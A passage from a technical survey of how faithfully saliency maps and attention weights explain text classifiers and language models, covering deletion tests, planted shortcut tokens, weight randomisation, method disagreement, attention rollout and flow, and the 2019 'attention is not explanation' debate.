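For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 keep 60% of two words on average. If the target is 45%, α is 2, and the scores become 0.81 and 0.09. The order of the words stays the same. For comprehensiveness, π is the expected share of words removed. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. These are the averages over five datasets:

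| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
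| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input. Value Zeroing blanks out one token's representation at a time. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's method, combines gradients and attention.

All the methods in the table beat random scores on sufficiency, but some don't on comprehensiveness. There, random scores tie with integrated gradients and beat both simpler gradient methods on Mistral, and they beat Value Zeroing and last-layer attention on Llama. Most methods have an advantage over random scores only when π is above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

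Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead looks fragile. It leads by only 0.003 on Mistral, and its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where it scored 2.398. Without BoolQ, its average is about 0.55, slightly below Value Zeroing and attention at 0.57. A value above 1 also means that removing some of the words changed the output more than blanking out all of them, so the perturbed inputs may be the kind of strange inputs that soft perturbation was supposed to avoid. Huang and Chan also used the same scores to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model.

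The ranking also depends on the type of deletion. Value Zeroing came first in an ordinary deletion test on Llama that removed 5% of the tokens at a time. I would be reluctant to choose a method based on any one of these tests.

Huang and Chan acknowledge that a text with zeroed embeddings still differs from natural text. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the model instead of the test. Steerling-8B trained on masked text, so a half-masked review resembles its training data. They call this condition validity and distinguish it from agreement, which requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention within a set tolerance. Masking during training provides validity but doesn't guarantee agreement. In "a great, great film", for example, the separate scores of the two "greats" would not predict the effect of masking both. The approach also doesn't help explain a model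 that never trained on masked text.

### Planting a shortcut

A deeper weakness of deletion tests is that nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided this problem by training models to rely on tokens they had planted. A shortcut is a simple rule that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Real models learn shortcuts too. For example, some sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

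They planted three types of shortcut, using new tokens that they added to the vocabulary:

- **Single token:** the token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 determines the label only if a further special token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The base datasets were SST2, IMDb and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. The researchers made each dataset 20% larger by adding synthetic examples, which are real texts with the shortcut tokens inserted at random positions and labels that follow the rule. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't treat a special token as a sign of a synthetic text.

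The next step is to check that the model uses the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues built a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. Models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of these texts right, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance. Nothing else in the texts could have predicted the label, so the planted tokens must be the most important ones. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

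With k planted tokens in a text, precision is the share of them among the k tokens with the highest scores. A second measure, mean rank, records how far down the list one has to go to find them all. Bastings and colleagues ran the tests on BERT and on an LSTM, an older type of network that processes tokens in sequence. The table gives the range of precision over the three datasets:

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
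|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Gradient L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

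The baseline in the fourth row is the unknown-word token for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT. Random scores never exceeded 0.10 on the LSTM.

### From LSTM to BERT

The saliency method that worked best on one architecture worked poorly on the other. Gradient times input found a single planted token every time in the LSTM but only 29% to 59% of the time in BERT. The gradient L2 norm scored 0.99 or more on seven of the nine BERT tests but about 0.5 on six of the nine LSTM tests. Those six tests used two-token shortcuts, so a score near 0.5 is roughly what finding one token of each pair would give. For ordered pairs in IMDb, finding both tokens meant going an average of 50 places down the LSTM's list.

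Simple tests also overestimated how well saliency methods perform. Gradient times input had perfect precision for single tokens in the LSTM, but only 0.35 for a token in context on IMDb.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, which might explain why the gradient norm did well. Gradient times input may have failed because BERT normalises each token's vector before the first attention layer. The method estimates the effect of shrinking a token's vector towards zero, but normalisation largely undoes that shrinking, however important the token is. This would also explain why integrated gradients from a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input on all nine BERT tests. If the normalised vectors hardly change along the path from zero to the input, the gradients keep nearly the same direction and the ranking stays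 the same.

For BERT, the baseline greatly affected the precision of integrated gradients. For single tokens in IMDb, precision was 0.59 with zero vectors, 0.99 with mask tokens and 0.28 with padding tokens, which normally fill up short texts. On SST2, the padding baseline was the best of the three, at 0.79. Increasing the number of points from 100 to 1,000 barely helped. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered precision on SST2 from 0.71 to 0.48 with the mask baseline.

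The method of reducing a gradient to one number mattered just as much. Averaging its components, which lets positive and negative values cancel, gave BERT a precision of 0.34 to 0.46, compared with at least 0.87 for the L2 norm. An earlier study found single planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to its use of such averages.

LIME was the most consistent method across the two architectures. In BERT, it usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, probably because fine-tuning had included unknown words but no masks. On SST2, for a token in context, it scored 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. This is fairly direct evidence for the objection about unfamiliar input.

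These figures come from a single training run of each model, on English texts with two labels. Jukić and colleagues add that planted tokens provide a correct answer only for the tokens themselves, not for how the other words should be ranked. Real shortcuts are also rarely as reliable as #0.

### Shortcuts in later models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a weaker and more natural shortcut in GPT-2, a 2019 language model that generates text from left to right. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. Only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, but accuracy fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original name in positive test reviews.

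Eshuijs and colleagues then made two versions of each of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the "negative" actor and one with a random name, and checked how well the saliency scores separated the two kinds of name. LIME and Head-based Token Attribution both separated them better than integrated gradients did. Head-based Token Attribution is a new method that multiplies each attention weight by the evidence for a label that the head copies from that token. It needs one forward pass, while LIME needs 3,000. The comparison is probably biased in its favor, because they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes this shortcut. They also warn that it could give a high score to a final full stop because information from the whole sentence has collected there.

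*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) varied the strength of planted shortcuts in BERT. On 100 Yelp reviews, the planted tokens had large SHAP values in the expected direction, and the values shrank as the link between token and label weakened. A faithful method should produce this pattern, but the test compares average scores and doesn't check whether the planted tokens rank first in each text.

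Comparable tests on current large language models seem to be rare. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) compares attribution methods on fine-tuned Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Mistral classifiers, but it judges them against the words that GPT-4.1 chose as important in each text. Two human annotators broadly agreed with those choices. The test therefore measures plausibility, as a comparison with words marked by people would.

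### Randomised weights, in images and in text

Another check is whether a map depends at all on what the model has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random values, or training the network on shuffled labels, and seeing whether the map changes. If it stays the same, it can't be explaining the model. Several methods for images failed this check, and their maps resembled the output of edge-detection software.

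Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the check on an image classifier, Inception, and a BERT sentiment classifier, randomising the weights one layer at a time from the output down. For each model, they computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the difference between input and baseline.

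Image maps made with the multiplier kept the outlines of the picture after randomisation. Without it, they looked random from the third layer on, and their structural similarity to the original map was almost half as high. For text, the maps changed with or without the multiplier, and their median cosine similarity to the original was close to zero.

The reason is that a pixel's score is its average gradient times its difference from the baseline, while a token's score is the sum of such products over all the dimensions of its embedding, 768 in the usual version of BERT. If the baseline is black, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so a white bird on a black background produces a bird-shaped map even from a random network. For a token, random weights make some products positive and others negative, and they largely cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues add that embedding dimensions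 have no visible structure comparable to the outlines in a photograph.

So the better result for text depends partly on summing the products across dimensions. With an L2 norm instead, positive and negative products would not cancel, and tokens with long embeddings might well keep high scores after randomisation.

The results also depend on the similarity measure. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared pixel rankings instead of visual structure, the correlation fell to about zero as soon as they randomised the last layer, even with the multiplier. Their averages cover only ten examples.

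Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. On BERT, for example, integrated gradients change when the weights do, but with a zero baseline they often miss a token that determines the label.

*Contrast-CAT* (2025) applies a related check to transformer text classifiers by comparing the map for the predicted class with the map for another class. The two maps ranked tokens almost identically for raw attention and for attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. For several methods that also use gradients, the two rankings were almost unrelated. A method can fail this check and still be useful. The gradient norm was the best method for finding planted tokens in BERT, but it gives the same map for both labels when a classifier has a single output for the two, because switching the label only reverses the gradient's sign.

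### Equally accurate models with different maps

Two models can make the same predictions and still produce different maps. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* tested this with four transformers, including BERT, on four datasets. The models in each pair had the same architecture, training data and pretrained encoder, and differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top. The paper compared their maps on texts where both models predicted the same label.

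The overlap between two maps was the number of tokens in the top quarter of both, divided by the number in the top quarter of at least one. It averaged 68% for gradient norms, so about four in five of the top tokens were the same. It averaged 56% for integrated gradients and was 35% in one case. Two random rankings would overlap by about 14%.

Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the models. If a review praises the film in six different ways, one model might rely mostly on "superb" and another on "wonderful". Madsen and colleagues point out that equally accurate models can have contradictory attributions, so even a faithful map describes only one of the many models that training could have produced. Retraining a classifier will probably change the explanations, even if its accuracy stays the same.

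A second comparison is harder to excuse. It replaced the trained top layers of a model with random ones and compared the maps before and after:

| Method | Overlap between two trained models | Overlap between trained and randomised model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input. The three gradient methods, all using the L2 norm, barely distinguished a second trained model from one with randomised classification layers, although SHAP did. However, the randomised model kept the first model's encoder, so some extra overlap was to be expected. This may also be why the result looks worse than that of Kokhlikyan and colleagues, who also randomised the encoder and summed the dimensions instead of taking the L2 norm.

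The same experiment showed that a good score on a deletion test is no evidence that the highlighted words are relevant to the task. Even on the randomised models, deleting tokens in the order of their scores changed the label sooner than deleting them at random, and SHAP needed only about half as many deletions. The methods may still be working correctly, because a randomised model responds to some tokens more than others, and a faithful method should find them.

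### When methods disagree

Saliency methods often give different maps for the same model and text. Bastings and colleagues show a BERT sentiment prediction in which the token "eastwood" scored highest under gradient norm, lowest under gradient times input and LIME, and in the middle under integrated gradients. A developer checking whether the model relied on actors' names could find support for either answer, depending on the method.

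Jukić and colleagues measured such disagreement on four datasets. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the rank correlation between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients was only 0.10 to 0.13, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Agreement also depended on the architecture. DeepLIFT and its Shapley-based variant agreed perfectly in an LSTM, but their correlation in DistilBERT was 0.16 to 0.28.

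Part of the disagreement comes from how agreement is measured. Jukić and colleagues give the example "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06, while another gives "great" 0.80 and reverses the order of the rest. Both maps would look the same to a reader, but their rank correlation is −0.43. Their Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues therefore prefer Pearson correlation. With this measure, the agreement between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients in DistilBERT rises to between 0.20 and 0.27, which is still low.

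They argue that a trained model can have only one true ranking of its inputs, so when two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. This seems too strong. In the "not good" example, occlusion and integrated gradients gave different scores because they measure different things, and both calculations were correct. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are faithful. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero performed identically at finding BERT's planted tokens, and both often missed them.

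Some of the disagreement also comes from the model. Jukić and colleagues suspected that methods diverge when the vectors at different positions become too similar to one another, so that each represents the whole sentence more than its own word. They tested this by adding a penalty during training that keeps each final vector h close to its token's embedding e:

penalty = (1/T) · Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − eᵢ‖²

where T is the number of tokens. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, this raised the average Pearson correlation between methods from 0.31 to 0.57 in DistilBERT and from 0.66 to 0.88 in the LSTM, with little loss of accuracy. A different penalty, which pushes the vectors away from their common average, usually helped too, but it lowered agreement in the LSTM on IMDb from 0.72 to 0.64. Surprisingly, the methods agreed less on examples that the models had learned easily than on ambiguous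 ones. Saturation might contribute to this.

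## Attention maps and the dispute over reading them as explanations

A saliency map takes extra computation and depends on choices such as the baseline, whereas a transformer computes its attention weights on every run. These weights look like each token's share of importance. In 2019 several papers tested that interpretation, mostly on recurrent networks with a single attention layer.

### From 144 grids to one score per word

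The usual version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it produces 144 attention matrices for a single film review. Colouring the review's words by attention requires choosing a layer, a head and a row, or averaging over some of them.

BERT adds a classification token to the start of every text and a separator token to the end. Its classifier computes the label from the classification token's final vector, so that token's row is the usual choice. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes a "raw attention" baseline that averages the heads of the last layer. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) averages over all layers and heads, so the same name can refer to quite different maps. Models that generate text usually have no classification token, and the natural choice is the row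 of the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

Rows and columns are easy to confuse. Take a text of two tokens with the matrix

A₁ = [[0.2, 0.8], [0.6, 0.4]]

Position 1 takes 0.8 from token 2, while position 2 takes 0.6 from token 1. Some methods sum each column to measure how much all positions take from that token, which gives 0.8 for token 1 and 1.2 for token 2. Column sums measure something different from the classification row, since they also count what goes to positions that the classifier never reads directly.

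Averaging over heads also hides differences between them. If one head puts all its weight on "superb" and another puts all its weight on the full stop, the average is 0.5 for each token, a pattern that neither head has. Eggen and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which some heads attended to fixed positions, such as the next word, and others to particular grammatical relations.

### Large weights on small vectors

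An attention map shows the attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08 to the output. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1 adds one of length 0.2, which is two and a half times as long, but the map would colour the first token four times as strongly.

Attention weights are always positive, so they can't show that a long vector may push the model towards the other label or in a direction that later layers ignore. The map also leaves out the residual connection. *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that information in BERT passes through this connection three times as often as through attention.

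Attention weights can be misleading, as separator tokens show. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) reports that an earlier study found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator, which carries no information about the text. A plausible reason is that softmax makes each row of weights add up to one, so a head must assign all its weight even when no token is relevant. If the separator's value vector is small, the weight it receives has little effect on the output.

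Many displays omit the separator and rescale the remaining weights. Suppose a row has weights of 0.90 on the separator, 0.06 on "superb" and 0.04 on "plot". After rescaling, "superb" has 0.6 and "plot" has 0.4, so the head appears to attend strongly to two words that had a combined weight of only 0.10.

In models that read from left to right, the first token often receives the excess weight. This is partly because a mask blocks each token from attending to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself, the second to the first two, and so on. If each token in a four-token text spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 in total and the last receives 0.25. A map of column sums would rank the first token far ahead, even though no token gives it more weight than the others available.

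### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to trace the weights of the upper layers, where each position already mixes many tokens, back to the input words. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

R = Ã_L · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁, where Ã = (A + I)/2

The first layer stands on the right because it acts first. For a worked example, let A₁ be the matrix above and let the second layer have

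A₂ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]]

Adding the identity and halving gives

Ã₁ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.3, 0.7]] and Ã₂ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.05, 0.95]]

Position 1 after the second layer takes 0.75 of its content from position 1 and 0.25 from position 2. Position 1 had in turn taken 0.6 from token 1, and position 2 had taken 0.3. The total from token 1 is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525. The other entries follow in the same way:

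R = [[0.525, 0.475], [0.315, 0.685]]

So each position draws mostly on its own token. This result depends heavily on the equal mix with the identity. Multiplying A₂ by A₁ without it gives [[0.40, 0.60], [0.56, 0.44]], where each position draws mostly on the other token. Reversing the order of the layers also changes the ranking for position 1, to 0.47 and 0.53. The equal mix is a convention, since real residual connections don't carry exactly half of the content, and in a close case it can decide which word ranks first.

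Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, the normalisation and the feed-forward part of each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) applies the method to transformers for tabular data and, because of these omissions, describes it as a diagnostic of how attention spreads rather than a faithful attribution.

### How repeated mixing flattens a rollout

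In the example, the two rows of R are more alike than the rows of either factor. With more layers, they can become almost identical. The Dobrushin coefficient κ measures how much the rows of a matrix differ, as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows. It is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when two rows don't overlap. Here κ is 0.3 for Ã₁, 0.7 for Ã₂ and 0.21 for R. If the model had 12 layers, made by repeating these two six times, κ would be 0.21⁶, or less than 0.0001, and both rows would be [0.399, 0.601] to three decimal places.

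A flat rollout gives every position the same map, so it can't show that one output depended on "superb" and another on "thin". The scores within that map can still differ. Biccari and colleagues prove that when κ is small, every row is close to the column averages of R, which can strongly favour some tokens. They also warn that near-equal rows are not evidence of learning, since repeated mixing can also produce them in an untrained model.

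*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) found that products of attention matrices from a trained transformer approach a matrix with equal rows faster than products of random matrices do. As the vectors in one layer become more alike, so do the rows of the next layer's attention matrix, which speeds up the convergence.

Biccari and colleagues had given a ceiling on the coefficient that needs only the attention matrix of each layer:

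κ(Ã) ≤ (1 + κ(A))/2

Multiplying these ceilings over all layers gives a ceiling for the whole rollout. Rola worked out that a layer's ceiling is exact if and only if two tokens with the most dissimilar rows each attend to themselves at least as strongly as the other attends to them. In the example, κ is 0.4 for both attention matrices, so both ceilings are 0.7. The second layer meets the condition, since 0.5 is more than 0.1 and 0.9 is more than 0.5, and κ(Ã₂) is 0.7. The first layer does not, since token 1 gives itself only 0.2 and token 2 gives it 0.6, and the true value there is 0.3.

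On the words of 512 texts, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, met the condition in 99.7% of text-layer combinations. The figure fell to 90% when Rola included the classification and separator tokens. But a ceiling that is exact for every layer can be far too high for the product. For DINOv2-L, an image transformer with 24 layers, the ceiling averaged 0.065 over 512 images, while the rollout averaged over those images had a coefficient of 0.0022. Checking whether a rollout map is flat therefore requires computing the coefficient of the rollout itself.

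A value of 0.0022 means that all patches of an image are nearly interchangeable in the rollout. But DINOv2-L's patch features work well for tasks such as outlining objects pixel by pixel, which would be impossible if they were all the same. Something the rollout leaves out, such as the value vectors or the true strength of the residual connection, must distinguish them. This is probably the most direct evidence that a rollout can misdescribe a working model, although it comes from an image model.

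Rola didn't test models that read from left to right, where flattening is more extreme. The first row of every matrix puts all its weight on the first token, so if the rows become equal, they must all match that row. If there are two tokens and the second splits its attention evenly between them, the second token keeps 0.75 of its weight on itself in each rollout factor. After 12 layers it keeps 0.75¹², or 3%, and the first token gets the other 97%.

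### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other proposal, attention flow, treats the same matrices as a network of pipes. Each token in each layer is a junction, and each entry of Ã is the capacity of the pipe between two junctions. An input token's score is the most that could flow between it and the chosen output position.

In the example, position 1 can reach token 1 by two routes. One has capacities 0.75 and 0.6, so it can carry 0.6. The other has capacities 0.25 and 0.3, so it can carry 0.25. The score is their sum, 0.85. Token 2 similarly scores 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. The smallest capacity on a route limits its flow, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the route, so long routes reduce the scores less than they do in rollout. The scores no longer add up to one because each token's calculation uses the network's full capacity.

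Qiang and colleagues report that attention flow somewhat outperforms rollout in certain cases but is too slow for large evaluations. Eggen and colleagues cite a proof that attention flows are Shapley values, while plain attention weights can't be. The payoff in the underlying game is the amount of flow rather than the model's prediction, so the method divides the flow fairly but may still explain the prediction poorly.

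### Weighting attention by gradients

Neither rollout nor flow refers to the output, so both give the same map whichever label one wants to explain. Gradient-weighted attention fixes this by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the chosen logit y with respect to that weight. Grad-SAM, a method from 2021, averages the results over L layers and H heads:

M = (1/LH) Σ A ∘ max(0, ∂y/∂A)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The gradient also brings back the value vectors. If a weight rises slightly, the layer's output moves along that token's value vector, and y changes according to the length and direction of the vector. Suppose both vectors in the earlier example point in the direction that raises y, with a slope of 1. The products are then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the ranking follows the actual contributions.

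Taking the maximum with zero discards everything that counts against the label, whereas AttCAT keeps the sign. For each token and layer, it multiplies the token's vector by the gradient with respect to that vector, as gradient times input does for embeddings. It then multiplies the result by attention weights, averages over heads and sums over layers. For "I do not like this movie", which BERT classified as negative, "not" scored +0.72 and "like" scored −0.37. A raw attention map could at most have highlighted both words, without showing that they had opposite effects.

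Qiang and colleagues compared the methods by deleting more and more of the top-scoring words from reviews and averaging the fall in the predicted label's probability. On IMDb, raw attention scored 0.298, rollout 0.331 and AttCAT 0.528. Four years later, in *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026) ran a similar test but replaced the words with mask tokens instead of deleting them. They got 0.329, 0.354 and 0.371 for the same three methods. The order is the same, but AttCAT's lead over raw attention shrank from 0.230 to 0.042, so much of the original lead may come from how the test removes words.

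### The dispute over recurrent classifiers

Researchers used gradients to test attention-based explanations before they used them to build such explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied BiLSTMs, LSTMs that read the text in both directions. The network produces a hidden vector hₜ for each word, one attention layer gives each vector a weight αₜ, and the classifier uses only the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ. If attention explains predictions in any model, it should do so in this one, because the weights are applied directly before the output.

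They argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. For each text, they compared the weights with gradients, computed with attention held fixed, and with the change in output after leaving out each word. The table gives the average Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Ranges show how the average varies across labels.

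| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradients | Averaging model, gradients | BiLSTM, leaving out words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

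Long texts contain many words with tiny weights, and the ranking of those words may be mostly noise, which lowers a rank correlation. But the same noise should affect the other measures, and gradient scores agreed with scores from leaving out words better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more on average.

The averaging model's column is the most informative. This model has the same kind of attention layer, but each hidden vector comes from a single word, with no recurrent network to mix in neighbouring words. Its correlations are much higher. This suggests that the attention weights describe the hidden vectors reasonably well, and that the problem arises when people read a weight on a hidden vector as a weight on the word at that position.

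Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would have led to a different prediction. They kept the trained model and its hidden vectors fixed, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted score was 0.01 in both cases. Shuffling that review's weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

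That conclusion seems too quick. In a BiLSTM, the hidden vector at "was" can contain information about "waste" and the rest of the review, so both sets of weights may give the classifier the same evidence. But the test does show that someone who saw only the second map would be misled about which word mattered.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test, asking only whether the weights rank the hidden vectors correctly and leaving aside the input words. Their method sets a weight to zero and rescales the others, so that weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Without rescaling, the sum would shrink to a size that did not occur in the classifier's training. Their classifiers predicted review ratings and question topics, with five or ten classes.

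In Serrano and Smith's tests, removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which supports reading attention as a sign of importance. But in 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the class that their main models predicted. These models attend over whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text, so the sentence with the highest weight is often a good part of the document. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is partly redundant, since any of several sentences may reveal that a question is about sport.

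They then removed items in order until the prediction changed. Ordering by attention weight often required fewer removals than a random order, but ordering by the gradient with respect to the weights often required fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order required fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. Ordering by the product of weight and gradient, which is essentially what later gradient-weighted methods use, often required slightly fewer than the gradient alone. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, which is a milder claim than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

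Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had treated each attention weight as independent of the rest of the model. In a real model, learned parameters compute the weights from the text, and those parameters are trained together with the other layers. The search for alternative weights could pick any values for each review separately, including ones that no trained model would produce. Finding such weights shows that the output layer can give nearly the same prediction with them, but not that the model could have learned to produce them.

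A fairer test trains a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter ran this test, one of four they proposed, and found alternative weights. They therefore object to the strength of the earlier evidence but don't claim that attention is always faithful. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) went further and trained models to put little weight on certain words while still relying on them. Such a model could mislead a developer who checks attention maps for words such as "he" and "she".

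Bastings and Filippova proposed dropping the dispute. Most of the papers in it were about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the likely user was a developer who needed a faithful answer. Saliency methods address this question directly and follow the whole path from the embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one point along the way. Using attention also saves little computation, since a gradient needs only one extra backward pass. They also found it odd that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients instead of using the gradients themselves.

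This is a good argument against using attention by default, but it is less useful for choosing a replacement. Gradient times input, for example, is a saliency method, but it often missed the planted tokens in BERT. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular method, and they accept that attention is worth studying for other purposes, such as learning what individual heads do.

### From one attention layer to many

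The search for alternative weights has no direct equivalent in a transformer. In a BiLSTM classifier, the attention layer comes last, so changing its weights changes only the final sum. In a transformer, changing the weights in layer 3 changes the vectors that enter layer 4, so layer 4 computes different weights too.

The result may also depend on how much a model relies on attention. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study by Vashishth and colleagues in which random attention weights barely hurt text classification, while even uniform weights substantially damaged machine translation. A BiLSTM moves information between words before attention is applied, so it can work with almost any attention weights. In a transformer, attention is the only route between positions, so random weights would presumably do severe damage. Attention is therefore essential to the transformer's computation, but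 this doesn't make any single weight a measure of a word's importance.

The problem of mixing does carry over, and it probably gets worse, because every layer mixes the positions again. So does Serrano and Smith's finding that attention is informative but noisy. Eggen and colleagues tested BERT classifiers by masking the top-scoring 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They added up the three falls in probability and divided by five, so the scores are lower than the average fall:

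| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Raw attention between all words | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.051 |
| Raw attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Gradient-weighted attention from the classification token | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Raw attention beats random scores everywhere, and weighting the classification token's row by gradients improves on raw attention by about two thirds or more. The choice of row matters almost as much, since Grad-SAM uses the same gradient-weighted matrices but adds up all their entries for a token, and on IMDb and AG News it does no better than raw attention from the classification token alone.

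These are masking tests of encoder models and have the usual weaknesses of such tests. For models that generate text, there is less evidence, and it is less favourable to attention. In Huang and Chan's comparison, last-layer attention did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness for Llama.

### Attention as an ingredient

Recent work rarely presents attention weights as an explanation by themselves. It feeds them into another method and tests the result.

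Eggen and colleagues use attention weights to compute Shapley values. In their simplest game, the players are words, and a group's payoff is the sum of the gradient-weighted attention its words receive from the classification token. Because the payoff is a sum of fixed amounts, each word's Shapley value is just its own gradient-weighted attention. The best attention-based method in their comparison is therefore plain gradient-weighted attention, as they acknowledge.

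Their other games add up scores for pairs of words. One uses the larger of the two weights in each pair. Eggen and colleagues say this rules out a shortcut, so for longer texts they estimate the result from 100 random groups of words. However, the larger of two fixed numbers is also fixed, so the shortcut for sums over pairs should still apply. Estimating the result reduced accuracy. On IMDb, the version with uniformly sampled groups scored 0.059, not far above the 0.039 for random scores.

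Eggen and colleagues also use attention to test for concepts, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra. A simple classifier learns a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. The method measures how the class logit changes when each token's vector moves in that direction, then averages these sensitivities, weighted by attention from the classification token. The weighting can change the sign of the result. If two tokens have sensitivities of +3 and −2, their plain average is 0.5, but weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5. They report results only for images and note that applying the method to text would require collecting suitable examples of each concept. They also say that nothing establishes whether the weighted or the plain average is right.

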